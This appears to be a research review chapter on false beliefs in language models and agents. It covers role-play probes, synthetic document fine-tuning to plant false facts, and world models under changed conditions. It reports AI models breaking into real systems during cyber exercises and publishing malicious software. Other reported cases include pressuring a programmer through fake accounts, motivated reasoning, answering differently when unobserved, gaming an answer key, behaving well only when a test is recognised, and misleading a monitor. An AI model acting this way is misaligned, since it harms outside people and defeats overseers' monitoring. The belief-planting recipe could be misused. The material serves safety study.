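This is a small version of the two-reporters problem, and the solution requires examples of lies for which the researcher already knows the true answer. Jayabahu could create as many of these as he liked, but nobody can create them for questions that only the model can answer. The prompt also stated the secret number, so the successful probe may have been detecting a stored copy of it.

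### Playing a historical figure

Role-play gives models an innocent reason to say false things. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun circles the Earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether the model's internal representation of the facts changes too. For each of ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past, the researchers wrote false statements that the person would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether.

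They measured each claim with truth probes, on a scale where the average false claim scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also ran two behavioural tests adapted from work on beliefs implanted by fine-tuning. In one, they had the model state the claim, then told it that many experts disagreed. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed what the model represented as true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character also had little effect. Character training, a more thorough method, taught the model a written description of the character's outlook, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The researchers compared these methods with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice,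 makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable because it concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. But the first two rows show that equally fluent role-play can accompany very different internal changes. When challenged, the model trained on answers in character stood by true claims 65 per cent of the time, so it didn't give in to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character.

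For individual statements, the probe scores matched the model's behaviour only loosely. The model stood by about 7 per cent of claims with low truth scores and 27 per cent of those with high ones. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, so a small change in probe scores together with a low rate of standing by false claims is better evidence than either alone.

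A long conversation may have a stronger effect than a prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 models conversations in which the AI took on a role. In one, the AI began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general facts but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so that false answers scored as true. This happened even when another model had written the whole conversation. Science fiction presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

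The two studies used different models and different questions, some of them about the AI itself, so the length of the conversation may not explain the contrast. The reversed readings could mean either that the model changed its beliefs about the topic or that the probe stopped measuring truth there. Lampinen and colleagues tried to prevent the second problem by training the probe partly on conversations where the model had to give the opposite of the right answer. Testing whether the model also reasons from the reversed answers, as Sturgeon and colleagues did with their characters, would help distinguish the two explanations.

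## False beliefs planted in models on purpose

Researchers who plant a false belief in a model know exactly which claim is false and can compare the model with an unaltered copy. This lets them measure how far the error spreads and whether the model otherwise still behaves correctly. Developers may also want a model to hold certain false beliefs, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods.

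### Training on documents from a false world

The main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The method has three steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world where the claim is true, including supporting details and consequences.
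2. Have a language model think up documents that such a world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise them. The documents treat the claim as settled.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, as in its original training.

The web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document make the model less likely to bring up baking temperatures in unrelated conversations. The documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

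The variety of the documents matters. When the researchers trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead, the model still repeated the false claim when asked about it directly, but used it much less in other tasks.

### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two that need less computation. The first was prompting, for which they had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best. The second was direct editing with AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a fact, such as France to Paris. They judged each method by how widely the model used the claim, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether the claim resembled real knowledge in the model's internal activity.

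To measure how widely the model used the baking claim, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, asked it about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and asked it to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Models given the prompt and models trained on documents both tended to use the false temperature, while edited models mostly didn't. Editing suits a single link between two short phrases, and the researchers struggled to break a detailed story into such links without losing what connected them.

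Slocum and colleagues challenged the planted claims in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models given a claim in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was very implausible. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen3-32B model with planted claims changed its position in at most 10 per cent of its written reasoning, even when told to think critically. The researchers suggest that developers may not have trained models to question their own beliefs.

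Truth probes trained on ordinary facts classified most planted claims as true and the real facts as false. The probes gave the same result for claims supplied in the prompt, even though the model readily dropped those claims when challenged, so this result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, researchers planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones together in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on these claims and on 20 topics they hadn't altered, leaving out one topic at a time for testing. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a planted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

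### Why some claims stay fragile

Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were the least stable. After training on documents about a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Under the definition of belief used here, neither the inverse cube law nor the true inverse square law fully describes what this model believes, because neither predicts its behaviour in both situations.

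A likely reason is that a basic claim has many consequences, and the model has learned from far more text that they are false. If gravity followed an inverse cube law and the Earth's year stayed the same, Saturn would take about 91 years to circle the Sun instead of 29. The synthetic documents can't contradict every such fact. Another planted claim, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, conflicts with much less of what the model has learned.

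The results fit this explanation. On most of the tests, the probability the original model gave to the false answers explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims. The least plausible claims also needed the most varied evidence. For one of them, the model gave the false answer 80 per cent of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50 per cent of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000.

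Warning labels did little to stop models from believing false documents. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened models' belief in only the least plausible claims. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make models believe it.

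Training the model to pretend that a false claim was true did not make it adopt the claim. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that included an instruction to pretend, and it stopped using the claim once they removed the instruction. This is consistent with the finding that training a model to answer as a historical figure hardly changed what it represented as true.

### How far the error spreads

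*What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes to track how three planted claims affected a model's other beliefs. One claim concerned a new planet, and a consequence of it would be that schools updated their science curricula. The table gives the results for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, before and after training. The last column shows how much higher the probe rated plainly true statements than plainly false ones.

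| Planted claim | The claim itself | Likely consequences | Their negations | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need frozen butter and other odd steps | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 | 0.88 → 0.78 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.88 → 0.73 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 | 0.88 → 0.67 |

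Only the claim about mathematics clearly spread to its consequences. In a smaller model, all three claims did, but training also changed unrelated beliefs.

The last column suggests wider damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* concludes that false claims in particular make it harder to separate truth from falsehood, because training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged. But training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject may explain much of the effect. The probe also gave the imaginary planet a probability of 0.85 before any training, which suggests that it partly measures plausibility, like the probes in the role-play study.

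Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found similar damage with a different test. Models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts. Their scores on three standard ability tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried to make false beliefs that they could switch on and off. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, and each document had its claim in a labelled slot at the start. When they put a new claim in the slot, the model treated it as its own knowledge in 86 per cent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. If they kept the training gentle enough, a claim had no effect outside the slot, and the model remained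 fairly good at telling real things from invented ones. But it gave these beliefs up more easily when a user objected, so they were easier to contain partly because they were weaker.

A planted belief may have no effect on what a model does. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' answers to direct questions, but not what they did in related tasks.

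Even a belief that passes all the usual tests can have unexpected effects later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as a way to help developers find those flaws. The model then approved of reward hacking across a wide range of questions and kept this view in debates.

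The researchers next used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat on coding problems. Such training tends to cause emergent misalignment, but telling the model in its prompt that cheating is acceptable can prevent it. They hoped the planted belief would also prevent it. Instead, the model scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across training runs) than models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

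Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad behaviour. When they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and certain ethical views, that link carried over into later training as intended. The model seemed to hold the planted belief in both cases, so the belief tests couldn't show which outcome to expect.

### Errors that belong to a character

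A 2026 research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tested whether a model will make mistakes because it has learned that its own character makes them. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents with the message "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". They then asked it about X under different system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Some prompts identified the model as Qwen3, and one identified it as Claude.

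In one case, the claim was that a certain enzyme doesn't need lipoic acid to work. Under every prompt, the model reported that Qwen3 believed this. The model also tended to answer as if the claim were true when the prompt said it was Qwen3, but much less when the prompt said it was Claude. Putting the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them didn't have this effect.

The model adopted harmful errors much less often. One was that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, forms only above 200 degrees, although it can form at room temperature. Two other false claims about dangerous chemicals gave similar results. The pattern had exceptions. The model seldom adopted a harmless error about haemoglobin, and it was equally likely to say that the Great Wall of China is visible from space whether or not the prompt called it Claude.

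Something seems to have stopped the false belief from leading to harmful conduct, but there are several possible explanations. The model may weigh the harm to the user. The harmful claims may have been less plausible, although the researchers doubt this. Safety training may also have taught the model to avoid certain dangerous statements whatever character it plays, in which case it would avoid only the dangers that training covered. Finally, the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate Qwen3.

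The barrier also depended on the model having access to the truth. The documents stated that X was false, so the model could give the right answer when the wrong one might hurt someone. A model that believed nickel carbonyl couldn't form at room temperature would have no reason to see its advice as dangerous.

### A check outside the agent

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) tested a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. They built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents drew water and hauled ore. A central ledger recorded the true state of the settlement and checked every action an agent attempted. The agents were simple programs with stored lists of beliefs, not language models.

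The researchers told all five agents about a batch of ore that had never existed. They simulated a week three times in each of three settings. Agents that trusted the source accepted the claim and together made between 837 and 961 attempts per run to act on it. When the researchers bypassed the trust check, the agents made between 884 and 992. Agents that distrusted the source rejected the claim and made none. The ledger rejected all 5,455 of these attempts, so the false belief wasted a lot of effort but never changed the settlement's record.

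The number of attempts depends as much on the programs as on the false belief, because the programs had no way to learn from a refusal. In a separate test, where another agent had reserved something they needed, similar programs tried between 39 and 42 times per run, while agents run by a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, tried between one and three times. Marsden and colleagues didn't give the language model the false claim about the ore. Distrusting a source isn't a general solution, because an agent that rejects everything from the source also rejects its true claims.

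The ledger could stop these actions because it recorded which ore existed. It would be much less useful for the agent that mistakes a company's live database for a practice copy. If that agent has permission to delete records, the ledger wouldn't block the command, because the records are real. A check on actions also can't catch a failure to act, such as when an agent leaves the water tank empty because it wrongly believes the tank is full. None of the agents in the experiment was trying to get around the ledger.

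The check must also be independent of the agents' beliefs. In another of the experiments, a tribunal had to work out who had sabotaged the mine. When it could read none of the physical marks left by the saboteurs' tools but could consult the agents' beliefs, it blamed an innocent agent in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to those beliefs, it reached no verdict in any of the 102 cases. But when the researchers gave agents true eyewitness memories of the sabotage, a tribunal that could consult beliefs named the right culprit in 16 more of 107 cases than one that could not.

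## False beliefs about the model's own situation

Most claims that researchers plant in models are about the outside world, such as baking temperatures or the law of gravity. A situational belief is a model's belief about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested, trained or used for real. Mistaken situational beliefs can be more dangerous, because an attack that would be harmless on a simulated network is a crime on a real one. In 2026 several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, broke into real computer systems during exercises that Anthropic had told them were simulated.

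### Exercises connected to the real internet

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking skill by having the model break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions didn't list which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions.

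Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents. A fourth was found in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others as serious.

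| Model | Outcome | How it described its target | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user data from a real company and, in one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | Simulated, after briefly suspecting otherwise | Continued |
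| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems | Simulated at first, real later | Stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's data | Part of the exercise | Continued after failing to end the task |

Opus 4.7 usually recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly believed it had permission to attack it. The company had almost the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic stopped the transcript at various points and asked, the model replied 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. Adding a record that showed a business several years old made little difference. The model acted against the company in 67 per cent of replays with the record and 69 per cent without it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted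 cut this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data. A firm message from the operator cut it to zero.

So the belief that predicted this model's actions was about permission, and the model had hardly examined it. Its reasoning addressed whether it was authorised in only 1.5 per cent of replays, and when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model answered every time that nobody had.

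The early version of Opus 4.6 had more justification for its behavior. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then broke into a company's system, which it took for another contestant's target. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. It was the only one of the four models that stopped because it had formed a true belief about its target.

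Anthropic first reported this as an encouraging sign, but replays made it look more like luck. When replays began at the point where the model had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of them. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. It might never stop if a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on.

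The model's belief affected whether it stopped. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the company was real, the model stopped every time, but it never stopped when the sentence stated that the internet was simulated. Good evidence, however, seldom led the model to the true belief. A separate copy of the model, shown the original's observations one at a time, took 66 per cent of them as signs of the real internet, while the original had read only 31 per cent of them that way during the run.

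The task also pushed the model towards the wrong answer, because a model with no acceptable way to give up has a reason to conclude that some other target is allowed. When Anthropic added instructions that let the model end an impossible task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

### What the edited transcripts showed

Early in its run, Mythos 5 suspected, correctly, that its internet access was real. It reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. It never seriously reconsidered that conclusion. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

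One explanation is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake and would have behaved well if it had known where it was. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript at two points, one when the model was only exploring what it could reach and another when it was about to commit to publishing the package. At each point, Anthropic added evidence that the connection was real, such as genuine certificate information, or evidence that it was fake. It then let the model continue and compared the next five turns with those from an unedited transcript.

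At the second moment, evidence of reality raised how often the model acknowledged that its target might be real, from about 11 to 88 per cent of replays. It still took actions outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays, whichever evidence it saw. At the first moment, the rates ranged from roughly 74 to 89 per cent, and neither kind of evidence had a significant effect. In one replay the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

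Anthropic also asked the model in these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 10 per cent of the unedited replays, 17 per cent of those with evidence of reality and 3 per cent of those with evidence of fakery. The samples were small, so the difference between 10 and 17 per cent may be due to chance.

The only edit to the evidence that stopped the attack was a line Anthropic added stating explicitly that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With that line in place, the model never published the package by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

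A false belief excuses an action only if the agent would have acted differently without it. Mythos 5's statements about its target changed a lot but its actions hardly did, so the belief in a simulation doesn't explain the attack in the way a simple mistake would. But saying that a target might be real is weaker than believing that it is. A model that stops only when it is certain the target is real would produce all of these results, including the effect of the final edit.

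On that reading, the model is reckless rather than indifferent to the facts. If attacking a real company is a thousand times as bad as failing an exercise, attacking is worth the risk only when the chance that the company is real is below one in a thousand. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5 per cent, which is 50 times that threshold. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent and continued. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its earlier admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

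Reminding the model of the task's limits worked well only briefly. Immediately after a message saying that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays. This fell to 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since the message, and to 40 per cent after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions make it more likely to continue and also affect how it interprets new evidence.

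### Stated and operative beliefs

In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted the model's written reasoning as accurate and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Written reasoning can omit what actually drives an answer, and several results suggest that something similar happened in these incidents.

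During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1 per cent of the results of its actions as real and 72 per cent as simulated, and ignored the question for the rest. When separate copies of the model were shown the same results one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but didn't do so during the task.

The timing also suggests that confidence in the simulation did not lead to the plan, because that confidence mostly grew after the model committed itself. Just after committing, the model acknowledged possible effects on real systems in up to 88 per cent of its answers to inserted questions. The figure fell to around 15 per cent about 180 actions later, and was near zero by the time the model published the package.

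The model also adjusted its answers to its audience. It acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. The tool's descriptions showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's written reasoning referred to a simulation. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence.

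Mythos 5's behavior is better predicted by assuming it would continue unless something ruled out a simulation entirely than by assuming it believed "this is real" or "this is simulated." Neither belief predicts what it did across all the edits, so neither describes it well under the functional definition of belief. The model trained on a false law of gravity had the same kind of divided belief.

The stated belief did clearly mislead another language model, which Anthropic used to monitor the transcript for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions without the written reasoning but only about 1 per cent with it, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

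### The same model in another test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. This time the evaluators had connected the model to the internet on purpose. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real programmer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

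Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the earlier transcript. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 details suggesting or stating that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four details added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

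Anthropic's single line had always stopped the original attack, so the two results seem to conflict. They may differ because of where the correction was placed. Anthropic put its line immediately before the model's next step, whereas AISI's additions were in a summary that the model then worked from for up to 50 turns.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three, all versions of Claude.

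The reasons that models gave for thinking the programmer was simulated were often bad ones. Mythos 5 noticed, for example, that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and inferred that an AI ran the project. But people who use such assistants keep the same file. The rule for updating on evidence shows the error:

new odds of simulation = old odds × (chance of the evidence if simulated ÷ chance of the evidence if real)

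If the file is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds should stay where they were.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the programmer was simulated. Honest mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning and that its likely motive was to finish the task, though they had little information about how Anthropic trained it.

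### Beliefs about training

Many of the environments where Claude models learn to act are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation will often be right during training. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by reasoning that a website or application was fake. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway. This was true, so no real colleague lost money, and the assumption would do harm only if the model made it about a real shop.

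Anthropic suggests that this experience may have made its models more likely to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. But it found no single cause, and training doesn't seem to have rewarded the excuse. In the tasks where the excuse was most common, its frequency fell from 0.65 to 0.14 per cent over Mythos 5's training.

Other training could have reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic took a half-trained version of the model and gave it more deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the finished model's training, partly because it feared they would make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake.

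Models also form beliefs about whoever grades them. While training another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed it addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently carried the idea over from tasks that had one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training to remove this habit and others. Even an accurate belief about the grader can make an answer worse. In one episode, Mythos 5 worked out that the answer was 7, then gave 6 because it thought the answer key probably listed 6.

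The most common situational error may be about the date. A language model learns from text that stops at some point, and people keep using it long afterwards. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a model reasoned that the true year was 2025 and that security certificates dated 2026 must therefore be fake. This kind of mistake almost never matters. It wouldn't affect a recipe translation, and in a letter it would produce a wrong year that anyone could correct. But in the July incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had treated the year 2026 on its systems as proof that they were staged. The error became a premise in the model's decision to publish malicious software.

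### Good behaviour in a recognised test

The opposite case is a model that behaves well because it thinks somebody is testing it. This is harder to detect, since nothing goes wrong during the test.

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios based on the AISI incident. They measured how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and read its reasoning to see why it held back when it did. The last column gives the share of runs in which the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

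| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
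| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. The result might differ with an easier target or a more skilled successor.

A model can suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. The two suspicions tend to have opposite effects on its behaviour. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them because nobody can get hurt, which can make it look more dangerous in a test than it would be in real use. Tests can also understate the danger, because a model generally refrains from attacking when it recognises a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

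Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The later Claude models did both far more often, and they were also the ones that almost never attacked.

Recognising the test more often could be enough to produce a fall that large. A model might attack in 60 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and never attack when it suspects an alignment test. If it were suspicious in 2 per cent of runs, it would attack in about 59 per cent of all runs. If a later version were suspicious in 98 per cent of runs, it would attack in about 1 per cent, even though its behaviour when it suspects nothing hadn't changed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. To separate the two explanations,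 one would have to prevent the same model from recognising the test, change nothing else, and see whether the attacks returned.

Anthropic's replays of its own incidents are some evidence of real progress, because the transcripts record real systems, not an imitation. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for Mythos 5. But each replay lasted only one turn, and at the point where the internal research model had begun acting against its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always proceeded.

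In 150 runs of a simulated version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to act harmfully after reaching it. The environment was in fact fake, so these figures are hard to apply to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in such tests as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also claimed that a real person was fake.

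Telling a model the truth about its surroundings is one partial remedy. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it may have given its models reason to doubt what was real by telling them they had no internet access when they did. It now asks evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment. An instruction still applies even if the description turns out to be wrong.

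During real use, some models also say that they are in a simulation. This mistake can make users safer if the model believes they are testers and so refuses a dangerous request it would otherwise have accepted. But a model that believes its users are simulated characters may decide that harming them doesn't matter.

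## What happens to behaviour when conditions change

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, but many other changes can also expose a wrong world model. After a change, the system may still behave correctly because its error doesn't matter in the new conditions. Otherwise, it may lose competence and do its task badly, or stay competent and do the wrong thing.

All three could happen to the delivery robot whose map still shows a demolished bridge. If its new round stays on one side of the river, it makes every delivery as well as before. If the round crosses the river, the robot loses time at the missing bridge. If the city has renumbered a street without updating the map, the robot still takes the best route there and avoids pedestrians, but it leaves each parcel at the wrong house.

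Bellot and colleagues proved that an observer often can't tell from an agent's past behaviour what it will do after conditions change. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that change the conditions on purpose.

### Driving with a poor model of turns

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) taught a program to drive a simulated racing car. They recorded 600 drives and used them to train a world model to predict what the car would see after each action. A person then drove inside the world model and chose the better driving in pairs of clips from it. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score driving.

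The program uses both models to plan. It carries out only the first part of the highest-scoring sequence of actions, then plans again from a new image.

A world model built from only 25 drives could barely reproduce turns, yet the car still drove them well. The car covered less distance and touched the grass more often than before, but the decline was surprisingly small. With a model built from 10 drives, it could manage only the simplest driving.

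Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model, which had learned that the car should stay on the road. Frequent replanning probably helped too, because the world model only had to rank the next few actions correctly before a real image replaced its prediction. If steering left would keep the car on the road for nine of the next ten steps and steering right for only two, a model that predicts six and four is wrong about both but still ranks left higher. The model may also have represented the turns better than its blurred pictures suggest, since its internal state could contain information that the pictures didn't show.

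The car could also drive the track in the opposite direction, and a wider road made little difference. On a narrower road, a version trained only on preferences couldn't stay on the tarmac. Another version, trained on answers that also marked unsafe clips, tried to stay on the road even when it barely fitted. At very sharp turns it sometimes stopped altogether, which was safe but not competent driving.

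Changing the colour of only the grass or only the road did little harm, but changing both made the driving much worse. The researchers think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass, and still worked well enough when one of these cues remained. If so, the error was in how the reward model scored driving, not in the predictions of where the car would go.

### A robot that fails when the background changes

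Other planners are much more fragile. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three world models on a task in which a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. All the models had learned from an expert's movements. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The starting positions and goals also came from an expert's movements in the first row, but from random movements in the other rows.

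| Conditions | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert positions | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Random positions | 51 | 51 | 20 |
| Random positions, new block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Random positions, new pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Random positions, new background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |

Changing the background colour cut LeWM's success rate from 51 to 6 per cent, although the background has no effect on how the block moves. Unfamiliar positions had already lowered the rate from 94 per cent. LeWM still did well when the background was nearly white, as in training, or green, like the target, but it failed with strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest that it relied on particular colour contrasts rather than on the geometry of the task.

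This is a loss of competence, like the taxi network's failure after detours. The robot's way of using plans may have made the loss worse. It carried out all 25 steps of each plan before looking again, so it couldn't correct a mistake partway through.

### Why average prediction error is a poor warning

Maes and colleagues measured the prediction errors of two world models, LeWM and PLDM, using 256 attempts in each of four settings that were progressively less like training. The errors grew from one setting to the next, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A rise in the average error could therefore indicate that conditions had changed, but the size of the error was a poor guide to whether a particular plan would work.

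A world model's average error counts all errors equally, but a planner's choice depends on only some of them. For example, a planner could compare 300 plans by how far from the target each would leave a block. If its world model overestimates every distance by 5 centimetres, the average error is 5 centimetres, but the planner still picks the same plan as it would with a perfect model. Another world model might be exactly right about 299 plans but predict that the remaining one will put the block on the target, when it would leave it 30 centimetres away. The average error is then only 0.1 centimetres, but the planner chooses the bad plan.

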